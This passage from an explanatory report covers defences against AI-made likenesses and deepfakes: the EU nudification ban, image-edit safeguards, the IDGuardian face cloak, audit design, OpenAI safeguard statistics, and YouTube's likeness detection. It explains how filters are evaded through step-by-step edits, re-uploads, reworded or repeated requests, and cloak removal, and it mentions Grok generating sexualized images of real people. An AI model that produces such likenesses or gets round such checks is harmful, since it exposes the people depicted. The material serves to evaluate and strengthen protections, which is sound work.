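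The most general response is a European Union ban that took effect on December 2. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, explains that it covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it designed the system for this purpose, or if such results are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and it hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent them. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover.

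National authorities will do most of the enforcement. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the EU's AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems embedded in very large platforms, which would probably include Grok on X. It's too early to know what safeguards the national authorities or the AI Office will accept as adequate. The ban covers fewer images than CCDH's definition of a sexualized image. A fake of Kessling in a bikini would have counted in CCDH's sample but may be legal under the ban if it shows no intimate parts.

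### Four ways to handle an uploaded photograph

A service that accepts photographs can refuse those with real faces, ask the user to confirm consent, forbid certain edits no matter who is pictured, or compare each face with a registry, which is the only one of these methods that requires identifying the person.

| Response | What the service must recognize | Permitted edits it blocks | Harmful edits it misses |
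|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse real faces | That a realistic face is present | Nearly all edits of portraits, including the user's own | Pictures whose faces the detector misses |
| Ask for consent | Nothing in the picture | A few, when an honest user can't reach everyone shown | Any edit by a user who lies |
| Match a registry | Who the person is | Welcome pictures of enrolled people, and pictures of lookalikes | Edits of anyone not enrolled |
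| Ban harmful edits | What the edit shows | Consensual or medical nudity, and innocent pictures near the limit | False but ordinary-looking scenes |

Refusing all uploaded photographs that show real faces gives the strongest protection to people who aren't on any protected list, and it would have prevented most of what happened on X. It also prevents users from restoring a damaged portrait or removing a lamppost from a family picture. Sora began with this rule and later relaxed it, which suggests that OpenAI or its customers valued the uses it blocked.

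Sora later required users to attest instead that the people pictured had consented, which doesn't stop someone who is willing to lie. The requirement may deter careless users, and it creates a record that could matter in a later dispute. OpenAI also watermarked every shared video made from a photograph of a person, and applied especially strict limits to photographs of children and young-looking people. It published no figures on how often users attested falsely, and would struggle to obtain them because most of the people pictured would never learn of the edit.

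The EU ban also requires specific, informed and explicit consent from the person depicted, but a checkbox attestation records only what the uploader says. A service that allowed sexual edits based on a checkbox would therefore take a large legal risk.

Registry matching should work better on uploads than on generated pictures, because an upload is usually an ordinary photograph, which face recognition was built for. False matches still become more likely as the registry grows, so a long list needs a very strict threshold. The main weakness is that a registry protects only the people listed in it. A company could instead accept a face only if it matches the verified owner of the account. This would protect everyone else with just one comparison per upload, but it would rule out group photographs and pictures of friends.

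A ban on harmful edits is a content rule, so it covers both private individuals and celebrities without requiring them to enroll. This seems clearly the best basic rule for sexual images, because so few legitimate users need the edits it stops. But it wouldn't help Kessling if someone put her in a photograph of a meeting that never took place. Only a registry match or a refusal to edit faces would reliably stop that picture, so a company that has promised not to depict her at all needs one of these as well as the ban.

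### When small edits add up

Editing usually takes several rounds, which creates a problem for any check that judges one round at a time. Suppose software scores how revealing a picture is from 0 to 100 and allows an edit if it raises the score by no more than 10. After *n* edits,

final score ≤ starting score + 10 × *n*

A photograph that starts at 5 can therefore reach 75 in seven edits, although the software would have blocked the same change in a single edit.

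A limit on the result itself removes this weakness. If the service forbids any picture that scores above 40, it blocks the fourth edit, which would bring the score to 45. The user then gains nothing by making the change in small steps, since every result has to pass the same test as a picture requested all at once.

Some harms, however, can't be seen in the result alone. The last picture in a series might show Kessling accepting an envelope from a property developer. Nothing in the picture is objectionable by itself, and each edit might have seemed trivial. The picture is damaging because the meeting never happened, and the service can discover that only by comparing the result with the first photograph and reading all the instructions together. A consent attestation may not prevent this kind of harm either. Kessling may have agreed only to let a volunteer brighten her portrait, but the volunteer's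 attestation would still be on file when he reached the tenth edit.

A user can hide a photograph's editing history by downloading the result and uploading it again in a new session. The service could check the upload for its own marks. Sora put visible and invisible signals in its videos, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to the app. Similar tools could connect a new upload with earlier edits, but they wouldn't reveal changes the user made in another program.

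The EU ban handles sequences of edits fairly well, at least for nudity. It exempts changes to existing material only if they do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. If no single edit increases exposure, the whole series can't increase it either. In practice, software measures exposure imperfectly, and a company might ignore tiny increases to avoid blocking legitimate edits. Those increases could then add up over several edits. The published checks of Grok don't include the number of edits used to make each picture, so we can't use them to estimate how often people succeed by editing in small steps.

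### How cloaking changes a photograph

The protections so far depend on the company that runs the model. Cloaking is something Kessling could do herself before posting a picture. The software adds a small change δ to the photograph *x*, chosen so that a generator *G* working from the altered copy produces someone who doesn't look like her. Xiong and colleagues write the goal as

minimize similarity(ID(*x*), ID(*G*(*x* + δ)))

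where ID turns a face into an embedding. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, no color value may change by more than 8.

Kessling can't know which generator someone will use, so the software optimizes δ against a stand-in whose calculations it can inspect. The aim is for the effect to carry over to other generators. IDGuardian, the researchers' method, uses a version of IP-Adapter built on Stable Diffusion XL as the stand-in. It is designed to disrupt both the step that reads the face and the step that draws it.

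For the reading step, the method lowers

identity loss = cos(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x* + δ)) + cos(*C*(*x*), *C*(*x* + δ))

Here *F* is the embedding from FaceNet, a face-recognition program; *C* is the embedding from CLIP, a general image encoder; and cos is cosine similarity. The loss is 2 if the cloak changes neither embedding and 0 if it makes both perpendicular to the originals. Using two encoders makes the cloak less likely to work against only one of them.

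For the drawing step, the method compares the noise that the stand-in predicts when it works from each version of the photograph:

*s* = −[ε(*z*, *t*, cloaked) − ε(*z*, *t*, original)] / √(1 − *a*)

As before, *z* is the noisy picture, *t* is the step, and *a* is the share of the picture that remains. The result, *s*, is the direction that moves a half-finished picture away from Kessling's face and toward whatever the cloaked copy suggests.

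The software then combines the two aims. If *g* is the direction of pixel changes that would raise the identity loss fastest, each update is

δ ← δ − 0.005 × sign(*g* / |*g*| − *s* / |*s*|)

Dividing by the lengths gives both aims equal influence, and the sign function moves every color value up or down by the same small amount. The software repeats this 200 times and trims any change that exceeds the limit. One photograph takes 47 seconds on a professional graphics processor, so cloaking 1,000 pictures would take about 13 hours.

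The changes are small but not strictly invisible. The quality score that Xiong and colleagues report implies a typical change of about 6 levels out of 255, close to the maximum of 8. Cloaked photographs scored 0.842 on a separate measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. This was narrowly the best score among the seven cloaking methods they compared.

### How much protection a cloak gives

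The researchers cloaked photographs of 50 people and tried to copy their faces with seven generation methods. They measured the cosine similarity between each generated face and the original, averaged over three face-recognition programs. The last three columns show the similarity when someone first compressed the cloaked photograph as a JPEG, blurred it, or treated it with Impress, a 2023 method for getting around cloaks.

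| Generation method | No cloak | Cloaked | After JPEG | After blur | After Impress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.036 | 0.141 | 0.220 | 0.132 |
| IP-Adapter, SDXL version | 0.582 | 0.126 | 0.340 | 0.376 | 0.329 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.675 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.462 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.147 | 0.183 |
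| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.405 | 0.400 → 0.174 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.301 | 0.322 | 0.316 | 0.293 |

For DreamBooth, the score after Impress is 0.174, and the 0.400 beside it is the score after someone added random noise instead.

On average, the cloak cut similarity from 0.50 to 0.23. The proportional drop was largest for the two versions of IP-Adapter, one of which was the stand-in that the software had optimized against. The cloak was much weaker against Infinite-ID, where a cloaked photograph still gave a closer likeness (0.444) than an uncloaked one did with the original IP-Adapter (0.382).

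An average score also doesn't show how many pictures people would still recognize, and a user needs only one good result. If a cloak reduced the chance of a recognizable picture from 90 to 20 percent, someone who made ten independent attempts would still have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one.

All seven methods draw a new face based on the photograph. If an editing program instead keeps the original face and redraws only the clothes, a cloak that confuses face encoders may not help, because the program never has to reconstruct the face. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether a cloak would have protected anyone from Grok's edits on X.

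### How long a cloak lasts

Social networks often shrink and compress photographs, which can weaken a cloak. In these tests, 73 to 89 percent of the average reduction in similarity remained after JPEG compression, blur, added noise or Impress. Blur reduced the protection most, which gives some idea of what resizing might do, since shrinking a picture also averages neighboring pixels. Protection weakened most against the two versions of IP-Adapter. With the SDXL version, compression alone removed almost half of it.

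Some scores improved after treatment, as DreamBooth's did with Impress. Xiong and colleagues suggest that compression can damage both the cloak and the facial detail a generator needs. Some of the protection that seems to survive may therefore come from the photograph's lower quality. The developers also ran these tests themselves, and a picture on a real platform may go through several treatments in a row.

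New generators are probably a greater threat than compression. Anti-DreamBooth, an older cloak designed to disrupt fine-tuning, lowered similarity from 0.525 to 0.433 for DreamBooth, but only from 0.582 to 0.548 for the SDXL version of IP-Adapter, which needs no fine-tuning. AdvDM, another older cloak, transferred better, lowering similarity to 0.398. Xiong and colleagues report that IDGuardian also reduced similarity in four commercial services, including Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about services that don't exist yet. Someone who wants to copy Kessling's face can wait for a better model, and she can't update the cloaked copies that other people have already saved.

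She also cannot cloak the pictures that are already online. Her official portrait, the local newspaper's photographs and recordings of council meetings all show her face uncloaked, and a training-free method may need only one of them. Other people also keep taking new pictures of her. Schools usually publish yearbook photographs like the Tennessee plaintiff's, so that plaintiff could have cloaked everything she posted herself and still been exposed.

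## Testing whether the protection holds

Kessling has no easy way to find out whether a company is keeping its promise to her. She could try to make fakes of herself, but even if 20 attempts fail, she still doesn't know whether another attempt, or a request she didn't think of, would succeed. An independent auditor could give her a better answer by testing many people with many kinds of request.

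### Choosing the people

An audit needs to include both famous people, whose faces the model has probably learned, and little-known people, whom it can usually depict only from a photograph. To cover this range, Alper and colleagues started with about 190,000 people who have English Wikipedia pages, used page views as a measure of fame, and selected people across the levels of fame. A purely random selection would have included few people at either extreme.

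The audit also needs pairs of people who share a name, such as Michael Jordan the basketball player and Michael Jordan the machine-learning researcher. Alper and colleagues' test doesn't account for such pairs, so an auditor would have to add them.

Names that are also ordinary words need separate attention, because a low miss rate for such a name may show only that the generator misread it. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes a test of three image generators on election candidates, in which names that also meant an object or an animal in English produced bizarre pictures.

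Each time the protection fails in an audit, the model produces an unwanted likeness of someone. *VETO* (2026) avoided this in its tests of harmful photo edits by using generated pictures of fictitious people. Two of its researchers independently reviewed each picture and its editing instruction, and kept the pair only if both agreed it was usable. A company could likewise enroll invented people in its registry and try to depict them. But no model has learned an invented person's face, and face-recognition programs may treat generated faces differently from photographs, so the auditor also needs real volunteers, including some famous ones.

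### Writing and repeating the requests

The auditor should write at least five kinds of request for each person:

- **Direct:** the name as the person normally writes it.
- **Misspelled:** typing errors, along with nicknames and other accepted spellings.
- **Translated:** the same request in other languages, with the name in other scripts where they apply.
- **Described:** the person's office, looks or history without the name.
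- **Image-based:** a photograph of the person, both in its original form and after cropping or compression.

Auditors can draw realistic test scenes from the news. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned 200 headlines about eight American politicians into image prompts and had a language model reword each one. They sent all 400 prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller service, StarryAI, every week for 18 weeks.

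An auditor should repeat requests on different dates because a provider's blocking can change. OpenAI blocked only one of the 400 prompts in every one of the 18 weeks, and Stability AI blocked only two. Stability AI allowed nearly everything until about two weeks before the election, then suddenly blocked roughly 64 percent of the prompts, so an auditor testing it in mid-October would have reached a very different conclusion from one testing it a week or two later.

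Wording also affected whether a prompt was blocked. When Stability AI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other version 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI did so only 25 percent of the time. These services have changed since 2024, so the rates may no longer apply, but trying only one wording on one day is clearly a poor way to test a protection.

The auditor should also have people write some of the descriptions. Hoag and colleagues warn that using a language model to write the descriptions in their test may have caused extra refusals, because some services may screen prompts with similar models.

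### Grading the pictures

An auditor has to examine the generated images as well as count refusals. Before passing Greene and colleagues' prompts to its image model, OpenAI rewrote most of them, and only 1 percent of the rewritten prompts still named a politician. Many of the requests that OpenAI accepted may therefore not have produced a likeness.

Face-recognition software can compare thousands of pictures with a reference photograph, but its scores only partly match human judgment. Alper and colleagues asked nine people to rate how closely each of 100 generated faces resembled the celebrity named in the prompt. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the software's scores. Software is therefore better for sorting the pictures than for making the final decision. For someone like Kessling, the human graders should include people who know her, such as neighbors, who may recognize a likeness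 that strangers would miss.

When the protection rarely fails, even fairly accurate grading software can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures really show a protected person. If the software finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900, it flags 288 pictures in total. The measured failure rate is then 2.9 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent. People should check every flagged picture, and also a random sample of the rest to estimate how many likenesses the software overlooked.

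### Permitted requests and the worst-protected person

To measure wrongful blocks, the auditor should also request images that the company's policy allows, such as a portrait for the bakery owner who shares Kessling's name, a picture of a lookalike, or a campaign poster that Kessling has approved.

The average miss rate can hide a complete failure to protect one person. If an auditor makes 50 requests for each of 100 people, and all 50 get past the protection for one person but none do for anyone else, the average is only 1 percent. The auditor should also report the rate for the worst-protected person.

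But that person may have been unlucky. Suppose everyone's true miss rate is 2 percent. With 100 people and 50 independent requests each, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one person will have four or more misses, an apparent rate of at least 8 percent. The auditor should retest the people with the most misses, using new requests, before concluding that the service protects them less well than others.

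### What OpenAI's two checks caught together

A company can measure things that an outside auditor usually can't, such as what each of its checks would have caught alone. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports these figures for a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automated grader judged each result ten times and found, by consensus, that 685 pictures broke OpenAI's rules. Repeating the judgment reduces the grader's random errors but not its consistent ones.

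The prompt check caught 529 of the 685 pictures (77.2 percent), and the image check caught 598 (87.3 percent). At least one of them caught 658 (96.1 percent), so the number that both caught is

529 + 598 − 658 = 469

The table shows the full breakdown and the results for thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request and can search the web before it draws.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
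|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image check only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt check only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, both checks missed the same 27 pictures, or 3.9 percent. If the checks had failed independently, the expected number would be about 20, or about 2.9 percent (22.8 percent of 12.7 percent).

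The difference arises because the checks tended to miss the same pictures. The prompt check caught 78 percent of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69 percent of those it missed. This is probably because innocently worded requests often produce innocent-looking pictures. The evidence for this overlap is modest, though, because independent checks would show a gap this large by chance about one time in 20.

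Without the combined figure, readers could have concluded very little. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the limits that apply when nobody knows how two checks' failures are related. If their miss rates are *a* and *b*, then

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

For OpenAI's checks in standard mode, the share could have been anywhere from 0 to 12.7 percent.

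The overlap between the checks' failures could be much worse for a rule that protects one person. If a company uses one registry for both its name filter and its face check, and Kessling's enrollment never went through, both checks will miss her every time.

In thinking mode, the checks together caught only 87.5 percent of the pictures that broke the rules. Each check was weaker, with the prompt check catching 47.8 percent and the image check 76.9 percent. Overlap between the pictures they missed explains little of the result, since the two checks together missed 12.5 percent and independent checks would have missed 12.0 percent. OpenAI says the thinking model often turns a harmful request into a safe picture. This may leave the checks with harder cases.

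Because of the same behavior, only 6.7 percent of the pictures in thinking mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0 percent in standard mode. Pictures that broke the rules and escaped both checks therefore made up about the same share of all pictures in each mode, 0.8 percent in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in standard mode. The thinking mode total of 6,944 pictures is larger because OpenAI reran the same prompts, so those pictures are less informative than the same number from separate prompts would have been.

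These results combine all of OpenAI's safety rules, including those on violence and sexual content, so they don't show how well the checks protect real people.

### What the scores for Images 2.5 and Sora 2 cover

In September 2026, OpenAI published results by category for ChatGPT Images 2.5. Compromising depictions of real people fell under "Other", a mixed category. For Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 1.64 percent of prompts in this category led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen. The results include no separate figure for people who have opted out.

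The 1.64 percent is a share of all the prompts in the category, most of which (74.5 percent) produced a safe picture. The system blocked another 23.9 percent. Among the prompts that would otherwise have led to an unsafe picture, the miss rate was therefore

1.64 / (23.9 + 1.64) ≈ 6.4 percent

This is the figure to set beside the 3.9 percent that both checks missed in the Images 2.0 test, although the prompts were different.

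OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in the category, but its percentages for Sunburst, the other new model and Images 2.0 are consistent with 15, 14 and 19 unsafe images out of about 914. If those counts are right and 90 of the prompts concerned real people, Sunburst's failure rate on those 90 could have been anywhere from 0 to about 17 percent, depending on how many of its 15 unsafe images came from them.

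The figures also don't show that Images 2.5 is safer than Images 2.0. In the "Other" category, the share of unsafe images shown fell from 2.08 to 1.64 percent, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference on this measure in any category. Comparing figures from different system cards would be even less reliable. Across all categories, Images 2.0 showed unsafe images for about 0.9 percent of prompts in the April test and 1.64 percent in the September test, probably because the prompts or the grading had changed.

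The scores for OpenAI's video model Sora 2 appear more relevant because one category is sexual content that uses a person's likeness. OpenAI tested the safeguards by collecting thousands of prompts from people trying to get around the rules and running them through a version of the model that didn't refuse. The safeguards stopped 98.4 percent of the resulting unsafe videos in this category and wrongly blocked 2.4 percent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's tables for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no comparable figure for wrongful blocks.

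A miss rate of 1.6 percent is good for such a test, but the safeguards could have stopped many of these videos by detecting nudity, without recognizing anyone. The score is therefore weak evidence that they would stop a fully clothed fake of Kessling taking a bribe. OpenAI published no score for non-sexual use of a likeness.

OpenAI has published a more specific figure before, in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The company had its language model GPT-4 write 500 prompts requesting public figures. It then used software to find faces in the resulting images, a multimodal model to name them, and people to review the names. An early version produced public figures in 2.5 percent of the images, and the released version in none. On 500 harder prompts from real users, the released version produced public figures about 0.7 percent of the time. A similar test with prompts requesting people who have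 opted out would show much more directly whether the company was keeping its promise to them.

### How repeated attempts change the odds

A user who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a miss rate of *p* = 1.64 percent, the chance of at least one miss is about 15 percent after ten attempts, 56 percent after 50 and 81 percent after 100. A safeguard with a low miss rate per request can therefore offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

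Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose 90 percent of requests succeed 0.1 percent of the time and the other 10 percent succeed 15.5 percent of the time. The average is still 1.64 percent. But if a user picks one request at random and repeats it 50 times, the chance of at least one success is only about 14 percent. The user will almost certainly succeed with one of the easier requests and will probably fail with any of the others.

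Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts to make AI systems comply with 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula predicts. For most systems, the average success rate across the prompts approached 100 percent much more slowly, because some prompts almost never worked.

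The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit for a user who keeps repeating one randomly chosen request. But real users can do better by changing their wording after each refusal and learning what works. The company can respond by penalizing accounts that keep breaking its rules or by changing its filters. So an auditor should report two results, one for repeating the same request and one for a skilled tester who adapts within a fixed number of attempts.

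Many users can have the same effect as one persistent user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with its models. The 1.64 percent rate doesn't apply to that total, because the test prompts were designed to cause failures and most users ask for nothing forbidden. But if one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, there would be 300,000 such requests a week, and about 4,900 would produce an unsafe image.

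### How many clean trials support a claim

If an auditor makes 100 requests for Kessling and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be well above zero. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the auditor needs enough clean trials that a service with a 1 percent miss rate would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 299. *R-BED* gives the corresponding numbers as 29 trials for a rate below 10 percent and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler version to surgeons. After *n* operations without a particular complication, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*n*. The 500 clean synthetic prompts for DALL·E 3 therefore support the claim that the rate for similar prompts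 is about 0.6 percent or less, but not that it is zero.

Small tests often miss rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model fails once in 1,000 requests, a test with 313 prompts will find no failures 73.1 percent of the time. The largest of the eight test sets it reviews has 2,100 prompts, too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

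With one miss, the auditor needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim that the miss rate is below 1 percent. The auditor should set the number of trials in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by chance.

The requirement also assumes independent trials. If an auditor writes 30 requests and repeats each ten times, the 300 results contain less information than 300 different requests would. If the correlation between repeats of the same request is 0.5, they are worth only

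300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent trials. Even with no misses, those would support a claim of only about 5 percent.

A separate claim for each of the five kinds of request would take 5 × 299 = 1,495 independent trials per person, or about 150 million requests for a registry of 100,000 people. An auditor could instead draw 299 people at random and run the same smaller set of tests for each. If the service passed for all of them, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail that set for fewer than 1 percent of the people on the registry. But protection could still fail for nearly 1,000 people, possibly including Kessling.

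## Finding fakes after they are published

Even a company whose service passed every test would protect Marta Kessling only from fakes made with that service. If someone makes a fake of her with another model and posts it, she needs to find it and get it removed.

YouTube has accepted requests to remove AI imitations of a person's face or voice since June 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos*. Before likeness detection automated the search, people had to find the videos themselves, and searching for her own name wouldn't have helped Kessling if the uploader had left it out of the title.

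### How YouTube looks for a face

To enroll, an adult agrees to face matching, supplies an identity document and records a short video of her face. YouTube makes a template from that recording and images of her face in videos she has uploaded. Verification can take up to five days.

The system then scans each new upload once, comparing every face in it with the templates of enrolled people. It is meant to show Kessling only faces that AI has generated or altered, but YouTube warns that it may also show her real footage of herself. This suggests that the system is better at recognizing faces than AI use. A councillor whose meetings are on video might get many such matches, and YouTube won't remove real footage as an AI imitation.

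The matches go into a list that Kessling can filter by view count or channel size. For each video, she can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if it reuses her footage, or archive the match and leave the video online.

False matches do less harm here than in a generator that blocks automatically, because a person reviews them. Suppose a platform has templates for a million enrolled people and receives ten million videos a day, each showing one person who isn't enrolled. At a false-match rate of one in 100 million per comparison, about 100,000 videos a day would match someone by mistake. Each enrolled person would get an average of one false match every ten days, which takes little time to dismiss. A platform can therefore use a looser threshold and miss fewer fakes. But enrolled people have to do the checking, which could be a lot of work for a celebrity. YouTube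 lets a channel's managers and editors help.

### From selected creators to all adults

YouTube built the tool with Creative Artists Agency and expanded it in stages. The dates below come mainly from Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*.

| Date | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Named testers, including the video makers MrBeast and Marques Brownlee |
| October 2025 | The first creators in the Partner Program, which shares revenue with them |
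| March 2026 | A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Entertainers and their agencies |
| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 or over, in countries where the tool is available |

Digital Watch's *AI deepfakes detection expands on YouTube for politicians and journalists* puts the Partner Program at about four million creators, which is how many could become eligible, not how many enrolled. YouTube didn't disclose how many people were in the March pilot or which countries they came from. A company executive told Axios (2026), in *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, that the risks of impersonation were "particularly high for those in the civic space." That description fits Kessling, but a small-town councillor may not have been chosen for the pilot.

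In April, YouTube let celebrities enroll in likeness detection without a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). Other adults still needed a channel in May. *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* (Bell, 2026) reports that any account holder can now enroll through the mobile app.

Voice detection is newer. In September 2026, YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices to its likeness detection. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, said the feature would arrive later that year. If the voice check only helps confirm face matches, it will miss a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face.

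YouTube began rolling out a separate tool for singing voices on December 4, according to Diab (2026) in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Participating artists can either leave an imitation up or ask YouTube to remove it. They can't yet earn money from those they leave up, Flynn (2026) notes in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. Content ID, YouTube's older system for finding copyrighted recordings, does let rights holders earn from matches.

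### Requests, claims and disputes

YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* states that a match doesn't guarantee removal. When someone complains, YouTube considers whether the video is realistic, whether viewers are told it is synthetic, whether the person is identifiable, and whether the video has value as parody or public-interest material. It also considers whether a public figure appears to commit a crime or endorse a product or candidate.

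Several of these factors would favor removing a realistic video of Kessling taking a bribe. A crude cartoon of her carrying a sack of money probably wouldn't qualify for removal. A brief glimpse of her face probably wouldn't either, because YouTube requires enough information for others to recognize her. YouTube may also give the uploader time to trim or blur the video before reviewing the complaint.

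Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. The uploader can accept the claim or dispute it on one of four grounds, which Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, sets out:

| Ground | What the uploader argues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | The person gave documented permission | Kessling approved a campaign video |
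| Parody, satire or public interest | The video is comedy, criticism or news | A comedian mocks her vote on the marina |
| Content not altered or made with AI | The recording is real | A resident posts footage of a council meeting |
| Claimed content doesn't appear | The video doesn't show or imitate the person | Kessling's twin posts a portrait of herself |

An uploader can't defeat a claim just by labeling the video as AI-made. Rijo quotes Google as saying that a label does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission."

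A claim can also reveal more than an ordinary complaint. YouTube promises not to give uploaders the name of anyone who files a privacy complaint about their videos. But on the new claims page, the uploader will see who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. If Kessling files the claim herself, someone who made the fake to upset her will learn that she has seen it.

### What the scan misses and what YouTube hasn't published

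YouTube doesn't scan older videos. If someone posted a fake of Kessling last year and she enrolls today, she has to find and report it herself. Since YouTube scans each upload only once, a fake that the system misses may stay undetected even after YouTube improves its matching.

People under 18 can't enroll, so the tool wouldn't help schoolchildren like those in the pictures Grok made. A parent can file a privacy complaint for a child, but has to know about the video first. The tool also scans only YouTube, so it misses fakes in private messages, on other platforms or on a website devoted to them.

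YouTube acknowledges that the tool misses some altered videos and asks people to report any they find. It also tells users that an empty list is normal and means the tool hasn't detected unauthorized use of their face. For Kessling, an empty list could mean that nobody has posted a fake or that the tool failed to recognize one.

The company's help pages and launch announcements don't include a miss rate, a false-match rate or a count of removals. The August announcement also omitted how long disputes take, how many succeed, and whether a person reviews every one. We know how the tool is supposed to work, but can't tell how much protection it provides. YouTube could measure the miss rate by uploading fakes of consenting volunteers, in several styles, and publishing the share that the scan found.

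### TikTok's and Meta's tools

TikTok first tested likeness detection with some American creators. Net Influencer's *TikTok Tests AI Likeness Detection Tool, Following YouTube's Playbook on Deepfakes* describes a process that closely resembles YouTube's. Creators verify their identity, TikTok scans new uploads, and the creators review the matches and report unauthorized posts or accounts. TikTok didn't disclose how many people took part.

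On November 20, 2026, TikTok announced a gradual global launch of its deepfake detection tool, ahead of European elections in 2027. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) describes the tool as open to politicians and accounts with many followers. Kessling might qualify as a politician, but the bakery owner who shares her name probably wouldn't. YouTube's tool is more useful to private people because adults don't need to be well known to enroll.

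According to its sign-up screens, TikTok searches AI-generated content for the creator's face. If the system searches only videos that TikTok has already identified as AI-made, it could miss the most convincing fakes. TikTok requires users to label realistic AI content, but someone who wants to deceive voters has little reason to comply.

TikTok also offers a public checker that looks for invisible watermarks and other data added to files by apps from its parent company, ByteDance. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, reports that the checker can't identify content made with other companies' tools. A positive result is therefore useful evidence that a video of Kessling is synthetic, but a negative one doesn't show that the video is real.

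Meta uses face matching for a narrower purpose. When it suspects that an ad misuses a celebrity's face to promote a scam, it compares the faces in the ad with that celebrity's. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that the company limits the number of images it checks this way. Starting with suspicious ads reduces the chance of false matches, but it wouldn't find a political fake that nobody paid to promote.

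### Recognizing a copy of a known picture

Hash matching searches for a particular picture rather than a particular person. A hash is a short code computed from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it can match only exact copies. A perceptual hash is designed to give similar-looking pictures similar codes.

PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash that Meta released publicly in 2019, works in four steps:

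1. Convert the picture to shades of gray and shrink it to 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Describe the result as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns of light and dark.
3. Keep the strengths of 256 coarse patterns and find their median.
4. Write 1 for each strength above the median and 0 for each of the others.

The distance between two hashes is the number of positions at which they differ. The hashes of unrelated pictures differ at about 128 of the 256 positions on average, and a common rule is to count a distance of 31 or less as a match.

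A simpler hash shows why some edits matter more than others. Divide a picture into two rows of four regions, with these brightness values:

200, 180, 60, 40
170, 90, 50, 190

The median is 130, so the hash is 1100 1001. Brightening every region by 20 raises the median to 150 and leaves the hash unchanged. Compression might change a few values slightly, but none is close enough to the median for that to change the hash. Mirroring the picture reverses each row and produces 0011 1001. Four of the eight positions now differ, which is the average for two unrelated pictures.

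Perceptual hashes usually still match after an image is compressed, resized or slightly recolored, but substantial cropping, rotation, mirroring or a thick border can break the match. A platform can also check mirrored and rotated versions, but it can't check every possible crop.

StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, uses hashes to stop the spread of intimate images. An adult selects a picture on her own device, the software computes the hash there, and the service shares only the hash with participating companies. The companies can then look for copies without receiving the original picture, her name or a template of her face.

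This works for both real photographs and fakes, as long as the person has a copy of the picture. But it can't recognize a new fake. If someone generates a second nude picture of Kessling in a different pose, its hash will probably be very different from the first, and she would have to submit that picture too. A face matcher could find both pictures because they show the same face. But a hash can find a known picture in which her face is too blurred or turned away for a face matcher to recognize, so platforms have good reason to use both methods.

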